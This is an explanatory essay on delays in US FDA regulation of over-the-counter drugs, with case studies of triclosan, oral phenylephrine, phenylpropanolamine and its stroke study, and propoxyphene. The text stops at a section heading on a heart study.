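Acetaminophen, also called paracetamol, is the painkiller in Tylenol and many cold remedies. It is a different drug from the acetanilid in the headache powders of 1905. Taking more than the maximum daily dose can lead to liver failure. In 1977 the FDA's panel on painkillers recommended a label warning that an overdose could cause severe liver damage. In 1998 the FDA required a liver warning for people who had three or more alcoholic drinks a day, but it did not require a general one until a final rule of April 2009.

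The first binding action came 21 years after the panel recognised the danger, and the general warning came after 32. Acetaminophen has not been withdrawn, because it is useful at the labelled dose. The delay is harder to defend than a delay in withdrawing a drug, because a warning leaves the medicine on sale. Yet changing a label required the same kind of rulemaking as removing an ingredient.

Triclosan is an antibacterial chemical that manufacturers put in soaps and hand washes. The panels that reviewed triclosan and antacids started work in the same year, but the two reviews ended more than four decades apart.

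| Step | Antacids | Antiseptics for consumer washes |
|---|---|---|
| Panel first meets | February 1972 | June 1972 |
| Panel reports | January 1973 | July 1974 |
| Proposed monograph | April 1973 | September 1974 |
| Tentative final monograph | November 1973 | January 1978; new versions in 1994 and 2013 |
| Final monograph or rule | June 1974 | September 2016 |

The antiseptics panel accepted only a few ingredients, not including triclosan. Over the next fifteen years, companies and others sent in petitions and new data, and the FDA repeatedly reopened the file to consider them. It split off first-aid products in 1991 and issued a new tentative monograph for other antiseptics in June 1994. For well over a decade after that, its only action on those antiseptics was to reopen the file again in May 2003.

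On 27 July 2010 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the FDA for unreasonable delay. The group was especially worried that triclosan and a related chemical, triclocarban, could help bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. In 2013 the FDA offered the court a timetable, which became binding that November through a consent decree (a settlement with the force of a court order). Within a month the agency issued a new proposal for consumer washes. Its final rule of 6 September 2016 excluded triclosan, triclocarban and 17 other ingredients, and took effect a year later.

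The rule came 42 years after the panel's report, but six years after the lawsuit and less than three after the decree. The science had advanced since the report, so the FDA could not simply have issued the same rule in 1975, but the agency worked far faster once it had a deadline. It removed triclosan because manufacturers had not shown that it was safe and effective for everyday washing. No official body had concluded that triclosan was probably harming people, so the 42 years are not a delay between recognised harm and withdrawal.

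The decree moved triclosan to the front of the queue, but the court could not give the FDA more staff, so the agency had less capacity to review other drugs. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, told Congress in 2017 that essentially all of the agency's capacity to review monographs over the previous three years had gone on the antiseptics decree, a 2014 law on sunscreens and urgent safety updates.

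### Six years for a rule

The procedure had so many rounds of comment partly because courts in the early 1970s were still debating whether some FDA regulations were binding or merely advisory. The agency wanted monographs that would survive a legal challenge, so it gave manufacturers plenty of chances to be heard. Courts soon settled the question in the FDA's favour, but the extra steps remained. Congress and several presidents then required federal agencies in general to estimate the paperwork that a rule would create, study its effects on small businesses and send major rules to the White House budget office with a cost-benefit analysis.

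The review was also short of money. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge fees to companies that applied for approval of new drugs, but the agency could not spend those fees on monographs. In the 2016 fiscal year it spent $1.16 billion on the drugs covered by the fees, almost 150 times the $7.9 million it spent on monograph drugs, although there were more monograph products on the market than branded prescription drugs. Fewer than 30 people worked full time on the monographs.

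The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system in *Over-The-Counter Drugs* (2020). FDA officials told the auditors that a monograph rulemaking took at least six years and that the agency was critically short of resources to regulate the estimated 100,000 products sold under monographs. These are the FDA's own estimates, and an agency that wants more money and simpler procedures has reason to stress its difficulties. But the histories of acetaminophen and triclosan suggest that six years was, if anything, a low figure.

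While a rulemaking was under way, the FDA could warn the public and ask manufacturers to change their labels, but manufacturers could lawfully ignore the request and keep selling the product unchanged until the final rule.

GAO's example is codeine, an opioid that can dangerously slow a child's breathing. In 2015 two FDA advisory committees recommended that the monograph no longer allow cough and cold medicines with codeine for children. In 2018 the FDA announced that the risks of these medicines for children outweighed the benefits. Neither step required any company to stop selling them. The FDA could start proceedings against a company's approval for a prescription drug, but a monograph drug had no individual approval to withdraw, so officials had to change the monograph for every manufacturer.

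### The 2020 reform

Congress replaced the rulemaking procedure on 27 March 2020 in the CARES Act, a coronavirus relief law. As Bodie (2021) describes in *FDA Regulation of Over-the-Counter (OTC) Drugs*, the FDA can now add, change or remove the conditions in a monograph by administrative order. It publishes a proposed order with its reasons, takes public comments and then issues a final order, without the full federal rulemaking process.

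The FDA can act faster, by issuing an interim order first and considering comments afterwards, when a drug poses an imminent hazard to public health or when a label change would reduce a significant or unreasonable risk of a serious side effect. If this route had existed in 1977, the FDA could have used it for the liver warning on acetaminophen.

The Act also let the FDA charge OTC drug manufacturers fees for their factories and for requests to change a monograph. The fees now run through the 2030 fiscal year, according to an FDA notice (2025). Bodie points out that the reform left some problems unsolved, including the continued sale of drugs on which the FDA had never made a final decision.

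Faster procedures help only with the drugs that officials choose to take up. The FDA's *Annual Forecast for Planned Monograph Activities* (2021) listed codeine cough medicine among the safety orders that the agency intended to propose within three years. In September 2024, nine years after the committees' advice, codeine was still on the list of planned work in the fourth forecast, according to the trade publication HBW Insight's *US FDA Forecasts Monograph Program Activities As Overhaul Transitions From Construction Phase*. Two proposed orders that the FDA posted in June 2025 dealt with minor changes to tablets and with packaging.

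### Oral phenylephrine: approval and doubts

The reform's first contested case concerned phenylephrine, a decongestant in many cold remedies. It is supposed to shrink swollen blood vessels in the nose. The dispute is over whether the drug has any effect when swallowed. Nasal sprays containing it are not in dispute.

The FDA's panel on cold remedies reviewed 14 studies of oral phenylephrine and concluded in 1976 that the drug was safe and effective. Only seven of the studies found a significant fall in nasal airway resistance, a measure of how hard it is for air to pass through the nose, and five of those seven also found that patients felt better.

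An early comment to the FDA pointed out the weakness of this evidence. It argued that the unpublished studies were split between mild successes and total failures, that the one study in a respectable journal had found no effect even at higher doses, and that the body might not absorb enough of the drug. In its tentative monograph of January 1985, the FDA replied that the panel's studies and judgement, along with experience from clinical use and sales, were enough to call the drug effective. It confirmed that decision in the final monograph of August 1994.

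Few people took oral phenylephrine until the mid-2000s. Most used pseudoephedrine, the original ingredient of Sudafed, but criminals could turn it into methamphetamine, so new laws moved it behind the pharmacy counter and made buyers show identification. Phenylpropanolamine, another oral decongestant, had already left the market after reports linked it to strokes. Manufacturers switched to phenylephrine, sometimes in almost identical packaging. By 2022 Americans were buying more than 242 million packages of cold remedies containing phenylephrine a year, compared with about 51 million containing pseudoephedrine, according to FDA figures in *FDA Proposes Ban on a 'Useless' Decongestant, Phenylephrine*.

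In 2005 pharmacists began calling an advice line at the University of Florida about customers who complained that the new Sudafed did not work. Randy Hatton, who ran the line, and his colleague Leslie Hendeles obtained the old studies from the FDA and reanalysed them. On 1 February 2007 they and another colleague petitioned the agency for a higher maximum dose for people aged 12 and over, an end to the drug's use in younger children, and new research. They did not yet ask for a ban on the adult product.

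An FDA advisory committee discussed the petition that December. It had two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The petitioners' analysis found no convincing effect, while the industry's found one. The FDA thought neither was conclusive. The committee voted 11 to 1 that the standard 10-milligram dose might be effective, but called for larger and better trials.

### What the newer evidence found

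The drug company Schering-Plough, which later became part of Merck, had already brought new evidence to the 2007 meeting. In two studies, researchers exposed allergic people to pollen in a closed room and gave them a decongestant or a placebo. A single dose of 10 or 12 milligrams of phenylephrine worked no better than the placebo, while 60 milligrams of pseudoephedrine relieved congestion.

Merck later ran two more clinical trials, and Johnson & Johnson ran one. The FDA's *Proposed Administrative Order (OTC000036)* (2024) reviews the results. The researchers tested ordinary tablets at doses of 10, 20, 30 and 40 milligrams, and a slow-release tablet of 30 milligrams. None of the doses worked, which undermined the first petition's premise that people simply needed more of the drug. On 4 November 2015, some of the petitioners filed a second petition, which asked the FDA to remove oral phenylephrine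 from the monograph.

The tablets fail because the body breaks down nearly all of a swallowed dose before it reaches the general circulation. Absorption studies show that less than 1% arrives in active form, or under 0.1 milligrams from a 10-milligram tablet. The FDA calculated that a person would have to swallow about 50 milligrams to raise systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two standard readings, by 5 points. Blood pressure is only a rough guide to what happens in the nose, but the figure suggests that even 40 milligrams is too little. A dose large enough to clear the nose might be dangerous to the heart and blood vessels.

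Much of the favourable evidence from before 1976 came from one contract laboratory, Elizabeth Biochemical, and other researchers could not reproduce most of it. Hatton suspected fraud. The numbers were unusually consistent, and a later analysis found that the digit 5 appeared too often in the first decimal place. Undark reports that FDA reviewers independently had similar doubts and called the results "too good to be real". They said it was impossible to investigate after more than fifty years, and nobody has proved the allegation.

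The advisory committee met again on 11 and 12 September 2023 and voted 16 to 0 that the evidence did not show oral phenylephrine to be effective at the permitted dose. Most members saw no need for further research. The vote came more than 16 years after the first petition and 38 years after the FDA had rejected much the same criticism. On 8 November 2024, the FDA issued a proposed order to remove the drug.

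### Ineffective but not dangerous

The FDA's review found no safety problem with oral phenylephrine at the labelled dose. Peter Stein, head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told reporters that "there is no safety concern" (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA proposes removing oral phenylephrine from use in nasal decongestants*). The formula for excess cases gives zero for a drug that injures nobody, however long it stays on sale.

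The delay still does some harm. Americans spend more than $1 billion a year on decongestants with phenylephrine, and people who buy them miss the relief that pseudoephedrine or a nasal spray could give. Many of the few users who reported side effects had exceeded the dose on the label, and the FDA suggested they may have done so because the drug was not working. But these harms are much less serious than strokes or liver failure. Officials who have to choose should deal with a dangerous drug before phenylephrine, so the long delay over phenylephrine is poor evidence of how slowly they would act on a serious injury.

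Regulators rarely act on inefficacy. Once a drug has approval, its maker has little reason to pay for another trial that could only hurt the product. "Drug ineffective" has been the most common complaint in the FDA's database of side-effect reports in recent decades, yet nearly all withdrawals have been for safety reasons. Approval can also protect a product in court. A law firm hired Hatton as a witness in a suit over phenylephrine, but the court dismissed the case, largely, he said, because the drug still had FDA approval. The plaintiffs have appealed. Shops were free to act sooner, and after the 2023 vote the pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling products in which phenylephrine was the only active ingredient.

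### The industry's objections

The Consumer Healthcare Products Association (CHPA), which represents over-the-counter drug manufacturers, opposed the order from the start. CHPA (2024) argued that new data should be added to the older evidence rather than replace it. Its full response, *Amending Over-the Counter Monograph M012* (2025), points out that the newer trials that found no effect involved only people with allergies, whereas many customers take the drug for colds.

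The association relies heavily on a 1975 study of 200 people with colds, the largest of its kind. Half received 10 milligrams of phenylephrine every four hours, and the other half received a placebo. The investigators measured nasal resistance in 50 of them and found it 11% to 28% lower with phenylephrine over the first two hours. Patients on the drug also reported less stuffiness. The FDA objected that it had not seen how the investigators guarded against bias or scored symptoms, and that they had tested many time points without allowing for the greater risk of a positive result by chance. The association replied with a 430-page file, which the FDA itself had released in 2012, containing the study's protocols.

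That seems to answer the complaint about missing documents. Nobody has repeated the best allergy trials in people with colds, but a swallowed tablet has to be absorbed before it can treat either condition, and nothing suggests that a cold greatly increases absorption. One favourable study from 1975 is weak evidence against both the absorption figures and the later trials.

CHPA's evidence from consumers is weaker still. Half of American households bought phenylephrine products in the year to April 2023, and more than two-thirds of those bought them again. In a survey of 1,200 adults, over 80% said the drug helped their congestion. But colds get better without treatment, and many of these products also contain a painkiller or another active ingredient. Researchers use placebos because people who feel better cannot tell whether the drug was responsible.

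The association's practical arguments are more persuasive. Phenylephrine is the only oral decongestant that people can buy without showing identification. Manufacturers typically need 12 to 18 months to reformulate and relabel a combination product, and shops order their winter stock in summer. These arguments support a transition period, which the FDA had already offered. Since the drug is not dangerous, a year's notice does little harm.

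### Still on sale in late 2026

Oral phenylephrine was probably the first drug to provoke industry opposition under the new procedure, according to HBW Insight's *US Proposal To Remove Phenylephrine From OTC Monograph Could Stress-Test Streamlined Process*. The FDA issued a proposed order 14 months after the committee's vote. It then accepted comments until 7 May 2025 and received nearly 3,000. At the end of that year the agency reassigned Theresa Michele, who had led the office responsible for the decision and had publicly supported removal.

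The FDA had issued no final order by April 2026, when Undark reported that the decision appeared to be in limbo. In July the FDA's *Key Information about Nonprescription, Over-the-Counter (OTC), Oral Phenylephrine* still described the removal as a proposal and told consumers they could continue to use the drug. The FDA appears not to have issued a final order by early December. Because it proposed to give manufacturers a year's notice, even an order issued that summer would have left the products on sale into 2027.

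By December 2026 the proposal was 25 months old, much less than the six years that officials gave as the minimum for the old procedure, so the reform may still prove faster. But Congress set no deadline for final orders, and companies can keep selling oral phenylephrine while this one is pending.

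## Phenylpropanolamine: from stroke reports to removal

Phenylpropanolamine was an ingredient in American cold remedies and diet pills until November 2000, when most manufacturers stopped selling it because of evidence that it caused strokes. Chemists made the drug in 1910, and doctors first injected it to maintain patients' blood pressure. It became a common oral cold remedy in the 1930s and a popular diet aid in the 1940s, as Mersfelder recounts in *Phenylpropanolamine and stroke*. By 2000 Americans were taking about 4.5 billion doses a year, according to California Healthline's *OTC DRUGS*. The products included Dimetapp, Triaminic, some kinds of Alka-Seltzer, and the diet pills Dexatrim and Acutrim.

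Phenylpropanolamine clears a blocked nose by narrowing blood vessels, and it can also raise blood pressure. The danger was haemorrhagic stroke, in which a blood vessel bursts and bleeds into the brain or the space around it. Many people who have this kind of stroke die or never fully recover.

### Reports and deferrals, 1969 to 1991

The FDA's *Phenylpropanolamine; Proposal to Withdraw Approval of New Drug Applications* (2001) dates the case reports that suggested a link with strokes to between 1969 and 1991, but does not describe the earliest one. The consumer group Public Citizen counted from 1979, when reports of serious reactions began to appear in medical journals.

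In 1976 the FDA's panel on cold remedies placed phenylpropanolamine in Category I, meaning safe and effective. A second panel gave it the same rating for use in diet pills, in a report that the FDA published in February 1982. By then the agency had learned of studies in which some doses raised blood pressure, so it asked for more data. In 1982 and 1983 it also issued notices against diet pills that combined the drug with the stimulants caffeine and ephedrine, but pills with phenylpropanolamine alone stayed on sale.

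In 1984, Jick and colleagues, whose results Mersfelder summarises, made the first attempt to measure the stroke risk. They studied members of a health plan who had filled prescriptions for the drug. Users had 0.58 times the stroke risk of non-users, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 2.9, so the data were reasonably compatible with the drug preventing nearly all such strokes or almost tripling them.

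The FDA put off its decision on phenylpropanolamine three times, leaving the drug out of the tentative monograph on decongestants in 1985, a 1991 rule that rejected 111 diet ingredients, and the final decongestant monograph in 1994. Companies could keep selling an ingredient while the decision was deferred, so for customers deferral had much the same effect as approval.

A 1990 review of the medical literature found 142 published cases of harm from phenylpropanolamine, including 24 of bleeding in or around the brain. Nine of those 24 patients had taken the recommended amount, and the rest had taken too much. In August 1991 an FDA medical officer, Heidi Jolson, counted 44 strokes in the agency's files, 35 of them haemorrhagic. Reports of 15 of these strokes came from the files of Thompson Medical, a diet-pill manufacturer. The company had not sent them to the FDA before 1991, because the law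 did not require it to.

### A study instead of a decision

In 1991 manufacturers and FDA staff met to plan a study that could settle the question. The manufacturers paid for it and chose researchers at Yale University, who submitted their plans to the FDA for review.

According to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, Representative Ron Wyden of Oregon asked the FDA about phenylpropanolamine's safety in November 1992. The agency replied in January that it would move the drug to Category III (too little evidence to decide) in a proposed rule due in early 1993. The Tan Sheet's *PPA Category III status for safety in nasal decongestants tentatively decided* reported that the agency was still describing this plan as tentative in May 1996.

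In March 1993, the FDA told the manufacturers' trade association that the reports could neither establish nor rule out that the drug increased the rate of strokes. In February 1996, the agency proposed new warning labels for all over-the-counter products with phenylpropanolamine. The FDA's *Rulemaking History for OTC Nasal Decongestant Drug Products* lists no final rule on those labels.

### The Hemorrhagic Stroke Project

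The Yale researchers ran a case-control study called the Hemorrhagic Stroke Project. *Phenylpropanolamine and the risk of hemorrhagic stroke* (Kernan, Viscoli, Brass and colleagues, 2000) reports the results. Between December 1994 and July 1999, the team recruited 702 patients aged 18 to 49 from 43 American hospitals who had just had a haemorrhagic stroke. It found 1,376 controls without strokes by dialling random telephone numbers in the patients' areas, and matched them to the patients by sex, age and race as far as possible.

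Interviewers asked both groups about all their recent medicines, without revealing which one the study was about. Participants showed the packet or picked the product out of a book of photographs. Patients counted as users if they had taken phenylpropanolamine in the three days before the stroke, and the researchers asked each control about a matching period. The study left out 389 patients who had died and 194 who could not communicate, so it did not cover the deadliest strokes.

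The researchers compared the groups using odds ratios. The odds of having taken a diet pill are the number of people who took one divided by the number who did not. The odds were 6 to 377, or about 0.016, for women with strokes and 1 to 749, or about 0.0013, for women without strokes. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of about 12, whereas a ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. Adjusting for smoking, high blood pressure, race and education raised the ratio to 16.58.

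A case-control study cannot measure risk directly, because the researchers choose how many patients and controls to include. But when a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which is the risk to users divided by the risk to similar non-users.

| Group and product | Users among stroke patients | Users among controls | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
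| Women, diet pills | 6 of 383 | 1 of 750 | 16.58 | 1.51 to 182.21 |
| Women, first use of any product | 7 of 383 | 4 of 750 | 3.13 | 0.86 to 11.46 |
| Women, cold remedies | 16 of 383 | 19 of 750 | 1.54 | 0.76 to 3.14 |
| Women, any product | 21 of 383 | 20 of 750 | 1.98 | 1.00 to 3.90 |
| Men, any product | 6 of 319 | 13 of 626 | 0.62 | 0.20 to 1.92 |
| Everyone, any product | 27 of 702 | 33 of 1,376 | 1.49 | about 0.85 to 2.6 |

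The FDA published only a lower limit for the last row, calculated differently, and the interval shown is estimated from that limit. No man in the study had taken a diet pill.

The confidence interval for diet pills is very wide because the result depends on seven women. Haemorrhagic strokes are so rare in people under 50 that 43 hospitals took more than four and a half years to find 702 suitable patients, and hardly any of those patients had recently taken a diet pill. If one more woman in the control group had taken one, the unadjusted ratio would have halved, from 12 to 6.

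The arithmetic shows where the uncertainty comes from. The variance of the logarithm of an unadjusted odds ratio is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts:

**1/6 + 1/377 + 1/1 + 1/749 = 1.17**

The single user in the control group contributes 1.00 of that total. The researchers needed more users to narrow the interval, because counting more women who had not taken the pills would barely have changed it.

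The stroke patients were also more likely than the controls to smoke (51% compared with 30%) and to have a history of high blood pressure (39% compared with 20%), which could have misled the researchers. They adjusted for both differences. The FDA also had the analysis repeated without anyone who had a history of high blood pressure, and the results were similar. Smoking and blood pressure are therefore unlikely to explain the whole diet-pill result, but the true ratio could be far below 16.

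The evidence on cold remedies was weaker. The odds ratio for women was above 1, but the interval included 1, and men showed no increase. Two other results did point to a risk. All 13 first-time users of the drug had taken a cold remedy, and eight of them were stroke patients. The odds ratio was 2.31 for people who had recently taken more than 75 milligrams, but about 1 for people who had taken less. Many slow-release cold remedies contained 75 milligrams per dose, and the labelled adult dosage was one dose every 12 hours.

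The danger to any one user was small. The researchers estimated that between one in 107,000 and one in 3,268,000 women who took a diet pill would have a stroke within three days because of it. But so many people took the drug that the FDA estimated it caused 200 to 500 strokes a year among people aged 18 to 49.

### From results to removal

The study reached its conclusions in October 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug firms stalled on strokes* (2004), but sales continued. The FDA received the report on 11 May 2000. The newspaper's editorial *A Prescription for Peril* accused the industry of concealing the findings, while the companies blamed the FDA for the delay. Tracy Patton, one of the stroke patients in the newspaper's investigation, collapsed at a theatre rehearsal in August 2000, three months after the FDA received the report.

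The manufacturers' trade association sent the FDA its objections to the study on 24 May. In September the agency's own epidemiologists recommended ending over-the-counter sales. An FDA advisory committee met on 19 October, and 13 of its 14 members voted that the drug was associated with a higher risk of haemorrhagic stroke, while the other was uncertain. Twelve members voted that it was not generally recognised as safe in decongestants, and 13 voted the same for diet pills, with the rest abstaining.

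On 6 November the FDA asked all companies to stop selling phenylpropanolamine and told consumers to stop taking it. The agency had no power to order a recall, but companies acted quickly. California Healthline's *Issues Consumer Warning on Products Containing PPA* reported that Walgreens and CVS had announced they would remove the products from their shelves. American Home Products, which made Dimetapp, recorded an $80 million charge, mostly for returned and unsold stock.

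The FDA's *Phenylpropanolamine-Containing Drug Products for Over-the-Counter Human Use; Tentative Final Monographs* (2005) acknowledges that the agency could not separate the effect of its request from the effects of publicity and the fear of lawsuits. Some manufacturers had begun replacing the ingredient before the announcement. Knapp's *Drug Firms Win Against Stroke Victims in Court* (2004) reports that the companies won the first three lawsuits to reach a verdict, but nobody could have known in 2000 that they would.

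### The final rule that never came

Formal action took far longer. In August 2001 the FDA proposed to withdraw 24 approvals for products containing phenylpropanolamine, on the ground that the drug was no longer shown to be safe. For products sold under the monograph system, which that notice did not cover, the agency proposed a rule in December 2005 that would move the drug to Category II (not generally recognised as safe and effective). By then it knew of no over-the-counter product containing phenylpropanolamine still on sale.

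The FDA never issued a final rule on phenylpropanolamine. The 2005 proposal is the last entry for the drug in the agency's lists of rulemakings on decongestants and on diet products. According to the FDA's *Historical Status of OTC Rulemakings*, these lists show the status of rulemakings just before the CARES Act of March 2020.

The same Act of Congress appears to have closed the gap. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulation of certain nonprescription drugs*, an over-the-counter drug that the FDA had most recently proposed to reject became an unapproved new drug 180 days after the Act passed, unless the Secretary of Health and Human Services extended the period. The provision does not name phenylpropanolamine, but the 2005 proposal put it in this group. The deadline fell in September 2020, almost 20 years after companies had taken the drug off the shelves at the FDA's request.

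### Thirty-one years or eighteen days

| | Phenylpropanolamine |
|---|---|
| First signal | 1969 |
| Recognition | 19 October 2000: advisory committee vote |
| First action | 6 November 2000: FDA asks companies to stop sales |
| Withdrawal | November 2000 |
| Signal-to-withdrawal delay | 31 years |
| Recognition-to-withdrawal delay | 18 days to the FDA's request |

The first delay shortens to 21 years if it is counted from the reports published in 1979. The second depends on what counts as recognition. According to the *Los Angeles Times* editorial, the FDA had known since at least 1982 that the drug could cause bleeding in the brain, which would make the second delay 18 years. But the agency's position in 1982, and still in 1993, was only that the drug might cause strokes. The FDA's epidemiology office was the first official body known to have accepted that the drug probably did cause them,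 a few weeks before the committee voted.

The short delay reflects how quickly the FDA and the companies acted once they had the study, but it excludes the nine years between planning the study and acting on it. The table also shows no action on strokes before the request to stop sales. An earlier restriction on combinations with caffeine and ephedrine did not cover the ordinary products.

### Was it right to wait for the study?

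Sidney Wolfe, a doctor who directed Public Citizen's Health Research Group, told the October 2000 committee that the case reports had justified action long before. His *Testimony on Safety Issues with PPA* stressed that many victims were young and healthy and had strokes soon after taking the drug. It was also plausible that phenylpropanolamine caused strokes, because it resembles amphetamine, which can inflame blood vessels in the brain and raise blood pressure. The benefit was doubtful, since by 1979 the *Medical Letter*, an independent review of medicines, had found no good evidence that the diet pills produced lasting weight loss.

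The number of reports was much weaker evidence than their details. Americans took 4.5 billion doses a year, or about 12 million a day. If each user took three a day, about four million people were using the drug on an average day. If 10 in 100,000 people have a haemorrhagic stroke every year regardless of what they take, about 400 users a year would have one by coincidence on a day when they took the drug. The FDA had received 35 reports of such strokes in 22 years.

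Wolfe's case was therefore much stronger for diet pills than for cold remedies. A regulator does not need proof of harm to restrict a product with little lasting benefit, and the FDA had admitted that it could not rule the harm out. Wolfe informally surveyed colleagues abroad and found that Britain, Canada and India allowed phenylpropanolamine in cold remedies but not as a diet aid.

Other critics thought the FDA had gone too far. Ernst, Hartz and colleagues (2001), in *Phenylpropanolamine and hemorrhagic stroke*, accepted that the evidence of a stroke risk was compelling but thought it excessive to remove all products, particularly decongestants with a long record of safe use. They were right that the Yale study had not clearly shown a danger from cold remedies. But a long record of use is weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare and looks like an ordinary stroke. A later case-control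 study, *Phenylpropanolamine contained in cold remedies and risk of hemorrhagic stroke* (2007), found that the smaller doses in cold remedies also increased the risk, especially in women.

The FDA could not have known that in 2000, but it had other reasons to include cold remedies. A blocked nose is not dangerous, nobody could predict which users would have a stroke, and manufacturers could switch to pseudoephedrine or phenylephrine. The last reason was weaker than it seemed, because oral phenylephrine turned out not to work.

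The industry had paid for the study and chosen the researchers, then disputed the design. Wolfe pointed out that the industry's consultants could have raised their objections before the study began. That damages the industry's credibility but doesn't answer the objections, and the number of users in the study was small. The FDA had worried about this beforehand. The researchers had planned for enough people to detect a fivefold increase in risk on the first day of use, a target they chose because of time and cost. The study might have missed a smaller but still serious increase, and the companies could then have cited the inconclusive result as reassurance.

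The number of strokes caused by the delay is very uncertain. The FDA estimated that the drug caused 200 to 500 strokes a year among people aged 18 to 49, which would amount to 1,800 to 4,500 over the nine years from 1991 to 2000. The agency received only 16 reports from that age group in those years. If 5% to 10% of cases reach the FDA, as Wolfe assumed, the true number would be only 160 to 320. Either reporting was far worse than Wolfe assumed, or the FDA's estimate was too high.

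Acting in 1991 would also have had a drawback, because the researchers could compare users with non-users only while people were still taking the drug. If the FDA had removed the diet pills before the study, it could not have produced its strongest result, and the doubt about the risk might never have been resolved.

That argument does not apply to a warning, because with a label telling buyers about the stroke reports, the drug would have stayed on sale and the study would still have been possible, though perhaps with fewer users. The FDA later estimated that relabelling 350 product versions cost at most $1.4 million. It also argued that labels could not protect people adequately, because nobody knew who was at risk. But a woman deciding whether to take a diet pill could have used the information even if no doctor could estimate her individual risk.

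## Propoxyphene and Bendectin: one drug removed late, one removed without proof of harm

Warning labels, which would have been an easy precaution for phenylpropanolamine, do not always prevent harm. The FDA strengthened the warnings on the painkiller propoxyphene in about 1979, but patients continued to die of overdoses until it left the market in 2010. Lawsuits drove Bendectin, a treatment for pregnancy sickness, off the market in 1983, although the FDA had not found it harmful. For the next 30 years, patients went without a drug that was probably safe.

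### Thirty years of warnings

Propoxyphene is a weak opioid that Eli Lilly sold as Darvon and, mixed with acetaminophen, as Darvocet. The FDA approved it in 1957 on evidence of safety alone and in 1969 judged it effective for mild to moderate pain, according to the agency's summary in *MK Laboratories, Inc., et al.* (2014).

The gap between a useful dose of propoxyphene and a dangerous one was small. Like other opioids, it can stop breathing, but it can also disturb the heartbeat. The body turns most of it into another chemical that is more toxic to the heart and takes about three times as long to clear. This chemical builds up in regular users, and alcohol or a sedative may then be enough to kill them. Public Citizen's *Excerpts from the chronology of U.S. FDA inaction on Propoxyphene* (2010) sets out this evidence and the long dispute over it.

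In November 1978 Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to ban propoxyphene or move it to the stricter legal category for powerful opioids. The petition cited deaths recorded by a national network that monitored drug abuse. Donald Kennedy, then head of the FDA, believed that many patients, including elderly people with arthritis, depended on the drug and might suffer from a ban. The agency rejected the petition but required stronger warnings and accepted an offer from Lilly, the manufacturer, to educate doctors about the danger. In *Testimony on Propoxyphene (Darvon)*, Wolfe complained that Lilly's fierce opposition to a ban had drowned out the evidence.

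J. Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's drug bureau at the time, supported the decision. In 2009 he called it a "failed experiment", because no evidence had appeared in thirty years that it had done much to reduce deaths. Kennedy said he too would now decide differently. Public Citizen collected both statements for its campaign, but they are more believable because each man was arguing against his own earlier position.

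### Britain's decision

British doctors prescribed propoxyphene as co-proxamol, a tablet that combined it with a low dose of paracetamol. The Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the British regulator, first warned doctors about the drug in 1985. The regulator later opened a full review because of research on suicides. Between 1997 and 1999, 766 people in England and Wales killed themselves with co-proxamol, about a fifth of all suicides by drug poisoning (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2012, *Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales*).

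The Committee on Safety of Medicines announced a gradual withdrawal of co-proxamol on 31 January 2005. Its letter to doctors, *Withdrawal of Co-proxamol Products and Interim Updated Prescribing Information* (2005), put deaths from the drug at 300 to 400 a year in England and Wales, about a fifth of them accidental. Pharmafile's *Overdose deaths lead to co-proxamol withdrawal* reported that about 1.7 million patients took the drug, which works out to roughly one death a year for every 5,000 patients.

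The committee had no robust evidence that co-proxamol relieved pain better than a full dose of paracetamol. In June 2004 it had asked the public for information, but it found no group of patients in the replies for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. It had also tried stronger labels, but the regulator's chairman told the press that these had not reduced the deaths.

The rest of Europe followed. On 25 June 2009 the European Medicines Agency recommended that every EU country withdraw the drug (*Questions and answers on the withdrawal of the marketing authorisations*, 2009). The agency had considered further warnings and smaller packs, but judged them inadequate.

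### Why the FDA disagreed

Public Citizen petitioned the FDA again in February 2006 and sued in 2008 to force an answer. On 30 January 2009, an FDA advisory committee voted 14 to 12 against keeping propoxyphene on the market. On 7 July, less than two weeks after the European recommendation, the FDA rejected the petition and instead required a leaflet for patients and a stronger boxed warning, the most prominent kind of warning.

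The FDA gave its reasons in *Propoxyphene Questions and Answers* (2009). It had weighed the drug's benefits against its risks at the recommended dose, and it treated overdoses as a problem to be addressed with better warnings. The British and European committees counted both deliberate and accidental overdose deaths as a harm of the drug itself. Their approach seems better suited to a medicine that millions of people keep at home, because some of them will take too much regardless of the warnings.

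The two sides also judged the benefit differently. The FDA pointed to evidence that propoxyphene relieved pain, while the British committee wanted to know whether it did so better than paracetamol (acetaminophen). Both positions could fit the facts, since FDA staff had told the agency's advisory committee that most studies of acute pain found little or no extra effect when propoxyphene was added to acetaminophen. But the comparison mattered more because patients could switch to other painkillers. In Scotland, an overdose of propoxyphene with acetaminophen was ten times as likely to be fatal as an overdose of similar codeine tablets.

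Counts of American deaths linked to propoxyphene varied widely by source. The FDA's database of side-effect reports contained 91 deaths among people taking the drug from 1969 to 2005, according to Pharmaceutical Executive. Most had overdosed, usually on several drugs, and Janet Woodcock told reporters that this made it very difficult to work out what each drug had done. Yet propoxyphene caused 395 deaths in Florida alone between 2005 and 2009, according to figures from Public Citizen. The European agency had noticed the same discrepancy. Case reports and poison centres missed many deaths, and only forensic records and national death statistics showed the true scale.

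Florida has about 6% of the US population. If its death rate was typical, propoxyphene was killing about 1,300 Americans a year. The true figure was probably lower, because Florida had an unusually severe problem with prescription opioids, but it was surely far above the two or three deaths a year in the FDA's database.

The FDA also argued that European data had limited relevance because Americans used the drug differently. About a fifth of the British deaths were accidental, compared with 78% of those in Florida in 2007. But this difference does little to support the FDA's case. Removing the drug should save more lives where most deaths are accidental, because people who die by accident would not have sought another means of suicide. Warnings also have the best chance of preventing accidental deaths, but American doctors and patients had already had them for thirty years.

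### The heart study

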